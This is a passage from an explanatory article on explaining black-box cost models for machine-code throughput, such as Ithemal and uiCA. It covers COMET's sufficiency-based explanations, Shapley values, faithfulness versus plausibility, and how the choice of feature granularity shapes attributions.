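# Explaining black-box predictors to engineers: choosing the size of features and checking that explanations are faithful

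## What a black-box predictor is and what it means to explain one

A black-box predictor is a model that people can give inputs to and get outputs from, but whose inner workings they can't see or can't understand. Some models are black boxes because a company keeps the program secret. Neural networks are black boxes even to the people who trained them, because someone can look at every number in the network and still not know why one input got a high estimate and another a low one. An explanation of a black-box predictor names the features of an input that the model's output depends on.

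Models that predict the speed of machine code are a good case study. Their inputs are a few lines long, the engineers who want explanations have firm ideas about what makes code slow, and the correct prediction can be found by running the code on a processor.

### Blocks, cycles and waiting

A processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding one register (a small named store inside the processor) to another, copying a register, or fetching a value from memory. A basic block is a run of such instructions with no jumps or loops. *Ithemal* (Mendis, Renda and colleagues, 2018) defines a block's throughput as the number of clock cycles the processor takes to execute the block when repeating it in a steady state. A lower throughput therefore means a faster block, which reverses the word's ordinary meaning, but the field has settled on this usage. Three instructions can take well under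 three cycles because a modern processor runs several instructions at once and starts the next repetition before the previous one has finished.

An engineer can repeat the block by pasting copies of it end to end, which is called unrolling, or by adding a jump back to the start. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, give a two-instruction block that takes 3.44 cycles per repetition when unrolled on Intel's Skylake processors. Adding a jump makes the block longer but reduces the time to one cycle, because the processor stores the loop's decoded instructions and skips the slow step of decoding them again.

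Instructions use each other's results, which limits how many can run in parallel. If instruction 2 reads a register that instruction 1 writes, instruction 2 has to wait. This is a read-after-write dependency. Instructions can also conflict when a later one overwrites a register that an earlier one reads or writes. The processor can often avoid these conflicts by using a different physical register, but that doesn't remove a read-after-write dependency, because the later instruction still needs the earlier one's result.

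Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, compare many versions of the same block and keep the fastest, so they need many throughput figures. Running each version to measure its throughput is too slow. Mendis and colleagues processed about 13 instructions a second this way, while the prediction tools of the time processed roughly 500. A program or learned model that predicts throughput is called a cost model.

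### Ithemal and uiCA

uiCA is a cost model that people built by hand. Abel and Reineke ran small test programs on Intel chips to work out how each part of the processor behaves, much of which Intel does not document, and wrote a simulator that steps through a block cycle by cycle. Its predictions usually fall within about 1% of measurements.

Ithemal contains no description of a processor. Mendis and colleagues collected about 1.4 million distinct blocks from real programs, timed them on an Intel Haswell chip, and trained a neural network on 80% of them. Each instruction enters the network as a string of tokens that give its operation, the registers it reads and the registers it writes. The network condenses each instruction into a list of numbers, then condenses the sequence of instructions the same way and turns the result into a cycle count. The input doesn't mark which instructions depend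 on which, so Ithemal has to learn this during training. Ondřej Sýkora and colleagues point this out in *GRANITE* (2022), which presents a later model whose input does mark the dependencies.

Learned predictors are appealing mostly because they save labour. Chip makers bring out a new design every few years, and engineers must then redo a hand-built model's tables and rules, sometimes from documentation that is wrong. Mendis and colleagues adapted Ithemal to the Ivy Bridge generation by retraining the same network on new measurements, which take four or five days to collect. Its average error was 8.9%, against 18.1% for the hand-written tool llvm-mca. *Learned Cost Model for Placement on Reconfigurable Dataflow Hardware* (2025) also reports an advantage on other hardware. When a learned cost model guided the compiler, throughput was 5.7% higher for BERT-large and 1.3% higher for GPT2-XL,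 both large language models, and the advantage remained after large changes to the compiler's own software.

Accuracy is a weaker argument for Ithemal than it first seemed. Abel and Reineke object that early comparisons tested every tool against measurements of unrolled code, the kind Ithemal was trained on, even though several of its rivals predict loops. On their cleaned-up set of blocks for Skylake, Ithemal's average error was 8.28% on unrolled code and 13.66% on loops, compared with 0.45% and 0.38% for uiCA, a hand-built model. They think retraining would probably improve Ithemal's accuracy on loops, but they could not try it because the training set was not public. For well-studied Intel chips, then, uiCA is clearly more accurate, while Ithemal is faster (around 8 milliseconds per block once loaded, against 105) and takes less effort to build.

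Even Ithemal's advantage of taking less effort to build may not last. In *PERFREASONING*, Zhao, Sankaralingam and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write analytical performance models as Python programs for a simplified accelerator with two levels of memory. With its effort setting at medium or above, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that passed 84.7% to 88.4% of the hidden cases, while every other model tested averaged below 45%. An x86 pipeline is much messier to describe. Still, if language models become able to write readable simulators with little effort, one of the main reasons for accepting an unreadable one will weaken.

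Engineers do hesitate to accept predictions without reasons. According to *Tensor Seeks Layout* (2026), analytical cost models remain standard practice in production compilers, including the one for the Trainium AI chip. Learned components have got further in database query planning and datacenter scheduling. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) cites Bao, which steers a database's query optimizer, as evidence that a learned component can reach production when the existing system keeps control. But databases have the same problem with missing reasons. In *Opening The Black-Box*, Heinrich, Havrylov and colleagues (2025) observe that when a learned model misjudges the cost of a query, the administrator is left with a slow query and no idea why the model got it wrong. Zhao and colleagues add that learned predictors may fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an engineer can't tell from a cycle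 count alone that this has happened.

A hand-built model can also be hard to understand. Abel, Sharma and Reineke (2023) concede in *Facile* that the reasons for a block's speed are hard to extract from uiCA's cycle-by-cycle output. For an engineer who sees only the final number, uiCA is also close to a black box, and a method for explaining Ithemal can be applied to uiCA without changes.

### Three instructions and one explanation

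Chaudhary, Renda and colleagues (2024), in *COMET*, introduce such a method with this block:

```
1  add rcx, rax
2  mov rdx, rcx
3  pop rbx
```

Line 1 adds register rax to register rcx. Line 2 copies rcx into rdx, so it needs the result of line 1. Line 3 takes a value off the stack, a region of memory, and puts it into rbx. Ithemal predicts 1.3 cycles for Haswell, and COMET explains that prediction by the read-after-write dependency between lines 1 and 2.

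The claim is that keeping this dependency is sufficient for Ithemal's prediction to stay close to 1.3, whatever happens to the rest of the block. COMET tests this with perturbations, which are changed copies of the block. One of them replaces `pop rbx`, which takes a value off the stack, with `push rbx`, which puts one on, and leaves the dependency unchanged. COMET needs only query access, meaning that it submits blocks and collects predictions without looking at the network's weights. It therefore also works on a proprietary model that accepts queries.

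By contrast, the formula that Abel and Reineke wrote as a baseline for the other tools needs no explaining. It predicts the largest of three values: the number of instructions divided by four, the number of memory reads divided by two, and the number of memory writes. The block above has three instructions, one memory read and no writes, so the largest value is 0.75 cycles, which comes from the number of instructions.

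Chaudhary and colleagues conclude from their explanation that Ithemal relies on the right thing, because the dependency stops instructions 1 and 2 from running in parallel and an engineer would expect a bottleneck there. But the dependency may not be a bottleneck on real hardware. In a steady state, as Abel and colleagues explain in *Facile*, a dependency limits throughput only if it belongs to a chain that continues from one repetition into the next. Nothing in the next repetition reads rdx, so the chain through instruction 2 stops there. The chain that does continue consists of the `add` alone, which reads the rcx it wrote one repetition earlier. Intel chips since Ivy Bridge can also carry out many register copies without sending them to an execution unit. When Mendis and colleagues timed a similar pair, a shift followed by a copy of its result, the copy added little to the time of the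 shift.

The explanation can still be true despite this, because it describes Ithemal and not the chip. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model's output depends on, even if the model depends on the wrong thing. But this does show that a match with an engineer's first intuition gives little reassurance. It also shows that preserving one feature can preserve others. Whenever COMET preserves a dependency, it preserves the operations at both ends, so most copies that keep the link from 1 to 2 also keep the `add` and its own chain. The test therefore has trouble separating the effect of the link from the effect of the `add` and its chain.

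### Features and their size

A feature is any property of an input that an explanation may mention. For a basic block, the smallest features are single tokens, such as `add` or `rcx`, but anything computed from the tokens also counts. COMET uses only individual instructions, dependencies between pairs of instructions, and the number of instructions in the block. Ithemal takes tokens as input and is not given any of COMET's features directly.

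The practice of explaining a model in units other than its own inputs goes back to LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel. Explanations in those terms would be hard to understand, so LIME describes a text by which words are present and an image by which patches of similar pixels are present. The paper calls this the interpretable representation. In one of its examples, this made a problem easy to see. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's word-level explanation of one prediction rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the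 atheism class.

The chosen units also limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. A list of patches can't convey that reason, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

Granularity, how coarse or fine the features are, refers to two separate properties. The first is how much of the input a feature covers. A paragraph covers more than a word, and a large patch of a photograph covers more than a small one. The second is how specific the feature is. "Three instructions" is true of an enormous number of blocks, and "the third instruction is `pop rbx`" is true of far fewer. People confuse the two properties because the number of instructions is coarse in both senses, covering the whole block but specifying almost nothing in it. A feature can also be coarse in one sense and fine in the other.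 The full text of the block covers everything and is as specific as possible, whereas "the third instruction touches memory" covers a single line and leaves open which instruction it is. When Chaudhary and colleagues class instructions and dependencies as finer than the instruction count, the ranking rests mainly on specificity, since a dependency covers two of the three lines here and still counts as fine.

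### Local explanations, attributions and surrogates

COMET's explanation is local, meaning it concerns one prediction for one block. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, or over a whole class of outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues give a toy example, a cost model that predicts 2 cycles if and only if a block has eight instructions. "Eight instructions" is then a complete global explanation of the 2-cycle prediction. They doubt that real cost models have such simple global explanations, and they explain one block at a time.

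COMET's output is a set of features with no weights attached. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, a natural local attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value. Other models have no such obvious answer, and many researchers borrow one from game theory, the Shapley value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the extra profit the company makes when that person joins, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. For feature i out of d features,

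φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. The factorials weight each set so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

Two features have only two possible orders. This example uses the dependency and the `pop` from the block above. The 1.3 is Ithemal's prediction, and the other three figures are invented for the arithmetic.

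| Features present | Predicted cycles |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 |
| Dependency only | 1.1 |
| `pop` only | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.3 |

Adding the dependency first raises the prediction by 0.4, and adding it after the `pop` raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Adding the `pop` first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the prediction by 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between the predictions with both features and with neither. But the `pop` has no effect by itself. Its 0.1 is half of an interaction, an effect that the two features have only in combination, and the attribution doesn't show that.

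The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only additive attribution that meets three reasonable conditions. Lundberg and Lee brought this result to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates the conditions: the shares must together reproduce the model's output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes but relies on that feature at least as much as before.

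The conditions do not define what it means for a feature to be absent. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to choose one to represent absence. Chen and colleagues show how much an attribution can depend on that choice, using a linear model's prediction for one man, with zero representing "absent". His sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 if they code male as 1.

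LIME computes its numbers differently. It makes perturbed copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The small model is called a surrogate because people read it in place of the black box. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the black box is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The table above is a small example. A linear surrogate fitted to its four rows with equal weight starts from 0.65 and adds 0.5 for the dependency and 0.1 for the `pop`, the same shares as before. It misses every row by 0.05 cycles, because adding separate contributions cannot reproduce an effect that occurs only when both features are present.

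## What the explanation is for and the standards it must meet

An engineer who asks why a model made a certain prediction about a piece of code may want to repair the model, choose between two models, decide whether to deploy one, or make the code faster. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

### What engineers want to know

Repairing a model often starts from one bad prediction. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of a block whose six lines do the following:

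1. Copy edx, the lower half of register rdx, into ecx, the lower half of rcx.
2. Set edx to zero.
3. Add rcx and rax, subtract 1, and put the result in rax.
4. Divide the number in rax by rcx.
5. Copy rcx into rdx.
6. Multiply rax by rcx.

The block takes 39 cycles on a Haswell chip. uiCA predicts 36 and Ithemal predicts 23. The division on line 4 is far slower than most instructions. COMET attributes uiCA's prediction to the division and a read-after-write dependency between lines 3 and 6, and Ithemal's prediction to the number of instructions alone. An engineer can reasonably suspect that Ithemal gives the division too little weight. But the explanation describes only the model, so the engineer needs the measured time to know that the prediction is wrong. Heinrich and colleagues built this comparison into their tool for database queries, which shows how much each step of a query contributed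 to the predicted running time next to the time the step actually took.

Comparing two models on one block gives little guidance about which to use. Ritter and Hack (2022), in *AnICA*, gave several predictors the same 10,000 random four-instruction blocks. Even two versions of the hand-written tool llvm-mca differed by more than half of their average prediction on 23% of the blocks. AnICA condenses such disagreements into short descriptions. It takes a block on which two tools disagree and removes instructions as long as the tools still disagree. Then it generalizes the description of what is left, for instance from one particular instruction to any arithmetic instruction that reads memory, and keeps each change only if the tools still disagree on blocks that fit the new description. For many pairs of tools, ten descriptions covered more than half of several thousand disagreements. The method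 needs no measurements, which helps when two tools make different assumptions about how the block will run, but it can't show which tool is right.

Whether to deploy a model depends on what it will be used for. A database's query optimizer uses a cost model to compare possible plans for a query and pick the one it predicts will run fastest. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned models with the hand-written one in the PostgreSQL database. All seven had a lower median error than PostgreSQL's model on a database not used in their training. But when the models were used to choose the order of table joins, PostgreSQL's choices ran in 510 seconds in total, while the learned models' choices took up to 832. One cause was that the training data contained few bad plans, because an optimizer had already picked good plans for the training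 queries and time limits had cut off many slow ones. An explanation of a single prediction would be unlikely to reveal this. The engineer needs evidence about the whole range of inputs and about the decisions based on the predictions.

An engineer who wants faster code also needs to know which change to the block would reduce its running time. That depends on the processor, not the model. If the model is inaccurate, an explanation of it can lead the engineer to the wrong line, and even a correct explanation of an accurate model may identify something that isn't worth changing.

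Chaudhary and colleagues propose COMET for debugging, for choosing among neural models of similar accuracy, and for guiding compiler optimizations. It suits debugging best because it explains one prediction at a time. It is hard to work out which properties an explanation needs for a given use, because papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

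### Whether to explain a black box at all

Before explaining a black box, an engineer should check whether a readable model would be good enough. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data have meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved much more when the team could read the models, because they could then find and correct problems in the data. Rudin also objects that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

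Facile, the 2023 predictor from Abel and colleagues, illustrates why readable models of basic blocks are useful. It calculates the fewest cycles per repetition allowed by each stage of the processor's pipeline and by chains of dependencies, then predicts the largest of these limits. For the earlier block of `add`, `mov` and `pop`, two of these limits are 0.75 cycles for issuing the three instructions at four per cycle, and 1 cycle for the chain that the `add` forms with itself. An engineer can see from these numbers that the dependency chain constrains the block more than issuing does, and which instruction forms the chain.

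Across nine generations of Intel chips, Facile's average error was between 0.42% and 1.95%. On unrolled Haswell blocks, which suit Ithemal best, Facile's error was 1.26%, compared with 7.38% for Ithemal. Facile was also almost a hundred times faster. For these chips, Facile's results contradict Chaudhary and colleagues' reason for explaining models after the fact, which is that accurate prediction for a pipelined processor favours complex models.

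However, Facile covers only Intel Core processors and, like uiCA, needs new hand-collected measurements for each new design. It also assumes that every memory access finds its data in the fastest cache and that the processor predicts branch directions correctly.

Whole programs break those assumptions. *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) predicted the average number of cycles per instruction over stretches of 100,000 instructions, for randomly chosen processor designs. It also began by calculating a separate limit for each component. Taking the tightest limit as the prediction gave an average error of 65%. A small neural network given the limits and some further statistics reduced the error to about 2%. Much of the 65% comes from wrongly guessed branches, which the component formulas leave out, but the error was still 11% where no branches were guessed wrongly. The formulas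 also ignore how bottlenecks in different components overlap.

An engineer can inspect Concorde's limit for each component, but the network that combines the 3,873 input numbers is a black box. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues therefore still needed an explanation method, Shapley values, to find out how much each component contributes to a prediction.

An engineer who wants to know why a basic block is slow on an Intel Core chip should therefore use Facile. Explaining Ithemal makes sense for people who have to use or repair it, and as practice for settings where no readable model is accurate enough. Explaining a black-box model may also be the only choice when a supplier provides the model without its code.

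### Faithfulness, generality and simplicity

Chaudhary and colleagues require an explanation to be faithful, to apply to more than one block, and to be simple. Let M(β) be the model's prediction for block β, and let F be the set of features that the explanation names. Π(F) is the set of all valid blocks that someone could make from β by changing only features outside F, including β itself. In the ideal case, F is faithful if

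|M(α) − M(β)| ≤ ε for every block α in Π(F).

In words, no change outside the named features moves the prediction by more than ε. Chaudhary and colleagues set ε at half a cycle for Ithemal and uiCA. This fixed tolerance is loose for fast blocks and strict for slow ones. A prediction of 1.3 cycles counts as unchanged between 0.8 and 1.8, a margin of ±38%, while a prediction of 23 cycles has a margin of about ±2%.

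Naming every feature of the block always satisfies the condition. No features are left to change, so Π(F) contains only β and the prediction can't change. But this explanation would be the same for every model, including one that ignored its input, so it gives no information about any of them.

The ideal objective therefore rewards explanations that also work for other blocks. Ω(F) is the set of blocks in Π(F) whose predictions stay within ε of the original and for which F is a faithful explanation too. Among the faithful sets, the best explanation is the one that maximises

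|Ω(F)| − λ|F|,

where |Ω(F)| is the number of such blocks, |F| is the number of named features, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for each extra feature.

Nobody can compute this for real blocks. One seven-instruction block in the COMET paper has about 10³⁸ perturbations, and checking faithfulness would mean querying the model on every one that keeps the named features. Chaudhary and colleagues replace the exact requirements with two probabilities:

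- Precision, Prec(F), is the probability that the prediction stays within ε of the original when a perturbation is drawn at random from Π(F).
- Coverage, Cov(F), is the probability that a perturbation drawn from all perturbations of the block still has every feature in F.

COMET searches for the feature set with the highest coverage among those with Prec(F) ≥ 1 − δ. With δ set to 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so an explanation can pass even if 30% of the perturbations that keep its features change the prediction by more than half a cycle.

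The toy model that predicts 2 cycles if and only if a block has eight instructions shows how the two measures work together. Suppose that perturbing an eight-instruction block leaves each instruction unchanged with probability 0.5, deletes it with probability 0.165 and otherwise replaces it, roughly as COMET's settings imply. Suppose also that the prediction changes by more than ε whenever the block has any other number of instructions.

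| Features kept | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| First instruction | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Number of instructions | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Number of instructions and first instruction | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Only the two sets that include the number of instructions pass the threshold, and the smaller of the two has higher coverage. The practical objective has no separate penalty for extra features because adding a feature can never raise coverage. Every perturbation that keeps a larger set also keeps any smaller set inside it. Coverage is still an imperfect measure of simplicity, because if two features nearly always occur together, including both gives only slightly lower coverage than including one. A high-coverage explanation can therefore be longer than it needs to be.

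The practical version also weakens the generality requirement. Ω(F) counted only blocks that F explains, whereas coverage counts every perturbation that keeps F, whatever the model predicts. The precision threshold partly makes up for this.

### Sufficient and necessary features

COMET looks for sufficient features, which are enough on their own to preserve the prediction. Features are necessary if removing them changes the prediction. An explanation can be right about which features are sufficient but wrong about which are necessary, or vice versa.

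Chaudhary and colleagues wrote a simple cost model to test COMET. Its prediction for a block of instructions, in cycles, is the largest of several values: a quarter of a cycle per instruction in the block, the cycles for each individual instruction, and, for each read-after-write dependency, the sum of the cycles for its two instructions. Suppose a block has eight instructions, two one-cycle instructions form a dependency, and nothing else contributes more than one cycle. The instruction count and the dependency each give 2 cycles, so the model predicts 2.

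Keeping either feature prevents the prediction from falling below 2, so each is sufficient as long as the perturbations don't introduce something that raises the prediction above 2. Neither is necessary, because the other still gives 2 without it. If the engineer breaks the dependency, the instruction count still gives 2. If the engineer deletes two of the other instructions, the count gives only 1.5, but the dependency still gives 2. An explanation that names only the dependency is therefore correct in COMET's sense, but an engineer who acts on it won't lower the prediction.

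Abel and colleagues report that such ties occur on real processors, where several components are often bottlenecks for the same block. They used Facile to estimate the effect of making one component infinitely fast. The largest average speedup for any component on any of the nine chip generations was a factor of 1.17. So necessity matters more than sufficiency for speeding up code, and the engineer may have to change several features at once.

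The invented figures used earlier to illustrate Shapley values show the reverse case: 0.7 cycles with neither feature, 1.1 with the dependency alone, 0.7 with the `pop` alone and 1.3 with both. With a tolerance of 0.1, neither feature is sufficient alone, but removing either one changes the prediction by more than that. With COMET's tolerance of 0.5, the dependency becomes sufficient, because 1.1 is within 0.5 of 1.3.

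Researchers define necessity in different ways. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures it by changing one feature and counting how often the output changes. By that measure, the `pop` is necessary at a tolerance of 0.1. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter test, in which removing the features must return the average prediction to roughly what the model gives when all features are absent. The dependency passes because removing it lowers the prediction to 0.7, but the `pop` fails because removing it leaves the prediction at 1.1. The same paper proposes a weighted combination of necessity and sufficiency, which can be adjusted to search for purely necessary features, purely sufficient ones, or a balance of the two.

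COMET never removes the named features to see what happens, but its objective does favour necessity indirectly. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic version of each idea. Sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given the features, which is COMET's precision. Necessity is the probability of the features given the outcome. If COMET sampled its perturbations evenly, Bayes' rule would give

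P(features kept | prediction close) = precision × coverage / P(prediction close).

The denominator is the same for every explanation of a given block, so among explanations with similar precision, the one with the highest coverage is also the most necessary in this sense. In the toy example, the instruction count scores 1 and the first instruction about 0.6. When two features are tied, each can be absent while the other keeps the prediction the same, so even the highest score may be well below 1. COMET doesn't report this score.

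### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The odd-looking highlights would help people use the model by warning them of errors, but no highlight would reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. Studies of what engineers do with explanations therefore measure usefulness rather than faithfulness.

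Close agreement with the model's outputs isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model well and lead people to believe, wrongly, that the model uses race.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations written by different language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. The sample of models was small, and larger models tended to write better explanations, so model size may explain some of the correlation. A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects plausibility as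 a goal, arguing that persuading people is an aim of whoever gives the explanation and not a quality of the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is unrealistic, since an explanation always leaves something out. They want faithfulness measured by degree, and COMET's precision is one way to do that.

Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless rely on plausibility when they interpret their first example, the dependency between `add` and `mov`. Because the explanation matches their intuition, they write, "we can be confident" that Ithemal focuses on the correct features for this block and similar ones. That conclusion follows only if the explanation is faithful, the intuition is right about the chip, and the finding extends to other blocks, and the match establishes none of these. Precision is evidence for faithfulness, but the intuition is doubtful because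 the dependency doesn't continue into the next repetition. Coverage concerns perturbations of this one block, so it can't show how Ithemal treats blocks from other programs.

A match is also too easy to get. COMET uses features from hand-built cost models, so they all look sensible to an engineer. This block has only five: three instructions, one dependency and the number of instructions. An engineer could defend nearly any of them. The `add` has to wait for its own earlier result, the `pop` reads memory, and the number of instructions limits how fast the processor can issue them. Even if Ithemal relied on the wrong feature, its explanation would probably still look reasonable.

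COMET's explanation of uiCA's prediction for the block with the division is convincing but misleading in its details. It includes a dependency from line 3 to line 6 through the register rax. But x86 division puts its result in rax, so line 4 overwrites the value from line 3, and line 6 reads the result of the division. The real chain runs from line 3 through the division to line 6, then into line 3 of the next repetition. Perturbations that keep the division and the stated dependency also tend to keep this chain, which would explain how the explanation passed the precision test. An engineer who took the dependency literally would misunderstand what slows the block down.

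Engineers have better reason to trust Ithemal on another of the paper's examples, a five-instruction block that writes to memory twice. Ithemal and uiCA both correctly predict 2 cycles, and COMET's explanation for both models is the two instructions that write to memory. Abel and Reineke use a simple baseline formula that allows one write per cycle, which also gives 2 cycles. The measured time, the precision test and a known hardware limit all support the explanation, and an engineer's sense that it looks right adds very little.

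## Choosing the size of the features

An explanation can only include features that someone has listed as candidates. Chaudhary and colleagues fixed COMET's list before running any search. If they had listed single tokens instead, the same search on the same model would have returned different explanations. The choice of features matters even more for attributions, because it changes the scores as well as which features can appear.

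### Splitting and merging effects

When every input to the formula f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ − x₄ changes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 each for x₁ and x₂, 1 for x₃ and −1 for x₄.

The scores for x₃ and x₄ are right in every situation, because removing x₃ always lowers the output by 1 and removing x₄ always raises it by 1. The score of 0.5 for x₁ is the average of two cases and matches neither. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 if x₂ is present, because the product becomes 0, and changes nothing if x₂ is absent. An engineer who removes x₁ from the full input therefore sees twice the change that the score suggests.

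*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to whole groups of features instead of single ones. The group {x₁, x₂} gets a value of 1, and {x₃, x₄} gets 0. The 1 is correct whether the engineer removes x₁, x₂ or both. The 0 is correct for removing x₃ and x₄ together, but it hides their separate effects, each of which is as large as the first group's.

| Units | Scores | Problem |
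|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −1 | Removing x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output by 1 |
| {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄} | 1, 0 | Two large effects cancel |
| {x₁, x₂}, x₃, x₄ | 1, 1, −1 | None |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄} | 1 | No information about any part |

The best units here vary in size, keeping together inputs that work only in combination and separating the others. Effects can also cancel in real code, because a feature can lower the running time, as the added jump did in Abel and Reineke's example. A group containing that jump and a slow instruction could score near zero.

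Regrouping can also change a group's total score. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ have 2/3 between them. If the analyst merges x₁ and x₂ into one unit, the output needs both remaining units, so each gets 1/2. The pair's share has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, and x₃'s has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, although the model and the input are the same. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) also points out that merging features can change the scores of features outside the group. The scores before and after merging both satisfy Shapley's conditions for their own list of units, so the conditions don't determine which to report.

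Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of parts that each use only one group and the groups are statistically independent. When "absent" means 0, as in these examples, the groups don't need to be independent. The first formula splits into x₁·x₂ and x₃ − x₄, so the grouped values match the sums, but the product of three inputs can't be split this way.

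The two values can also agree when the conditions fail. In simulations, Jullum and colleagues added products of two inputs from different groups to a linear model. These products alone did not make the values differ, because both methods give each group half of such a product. The values did differ when inputs from different groups were strongly correlated.

Grouping also reduces computation. The number of terms in the Shapley formula doubles with every extra unit, so putting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. Grouping also helps when features are strongly correlated, because without it the formula spreads their joint contribution over many small scores and none of them looks important. But grouped scores give less detail. In the paper's car insurance example, the group "track record" raises the predicted chance of a claim for a driver who has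 ten points on his driving record and recently lost his licence for a time. The grouped score can't show which of these mattered more.

### Sum-of-Parts

A misleading score is easy to spot when there are only four inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the number of inputs grows, using two tests. A deletion test removes a set of inputs and compares the change in the output with the sum of those inputs' scores. An insertion test starts with every input absent, adds a set, and makes the same comparison. The total error is the sum of the absolute differences over all 2ᵈ possible sets, where d is the number of inputs.

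The simplest case is the product of d inputs that all equal 1. Deleting one or more inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0. Perfect scores would have to be 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1 for the two together, which is impossible because the scores add.

You et al. prove lower bounds on the total error, one for deletion tests on this product and one for insertion tests on a sum of two overlapping products. The bounds apply to any method that gives each input a single number, including Shapley values. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of inputs, based on curves fitted to results for 2 to 20 inputs.

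For the single product, a short calculation confirms the conjecture. By symmetry, no set of scores gives a lower total error than the best equal scores, and when the number of inputs, d, is even, the best equal score is 2/d. The total error is then the number of ways to choose half the inputs, minus 1, which is 5 for four inputs and 184,755 for twenty. This error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the two overlapping products, the paper's evidence is still the fitted curve, which matches its points less closely than the curve for the single product.

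But the number of tests also grows exponentially. Twenty inputs allow about a million deletions, so the average error per deletion is only 0.18, compared with 0.31 for four inputs. For insertion, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 200 over the same million sets. The proofs show that when inputs interact strongly, no list of per-input scores can pass every test. This is a narrower claim than the conclusion of You et al. that models built from per-feature scores are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data".

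The two tests can also disagree badly. For the single product, scoring every input zero fails only the insertion test that inserts everything, but it fails every deletion test except the one that deletes nothing. An engineer who ran only insertion tests could accept an explanation that gives no input any importance.

You et al. prove that grouping inputs can reduce the error to zero on every insertion and deletion test. If the terms of a polynomial use m different sets of inputs, m groups are enough. An insertion test counts a group's score only if the whole group is present, and a deletion test counts the group's score as lost if any member is missing. For the formula at the start of this section, the groups are {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} and {x₄}.

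This result is a limited guide to choosing units because it proves that suitable groups exist but gives no method for finding them in a black box. The groups may also overlap, which the grouped Shapley values above don't allow. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ needs x₂ in both groups. For the product of all inputs, the zero-error explanation is one group containing the whole input, which passes every test but doesn't show the engineer where to look.

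### Binning and encoding

Analysts make much of this choice when they prepare the data, before anyone runs an explanation method. They can record age in years or in ranges, for example, and can organize the same facts into different columns.

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. One table has columns for the number of payments up to three months late, the number more than three months late, and income. Another replaces the first column with the total number of late payments, so both tables contain the same information. The example applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. In the paper's toy formula, either the late payments or the income alone is enough to move the predicted risk of default from about 0 to about 1.

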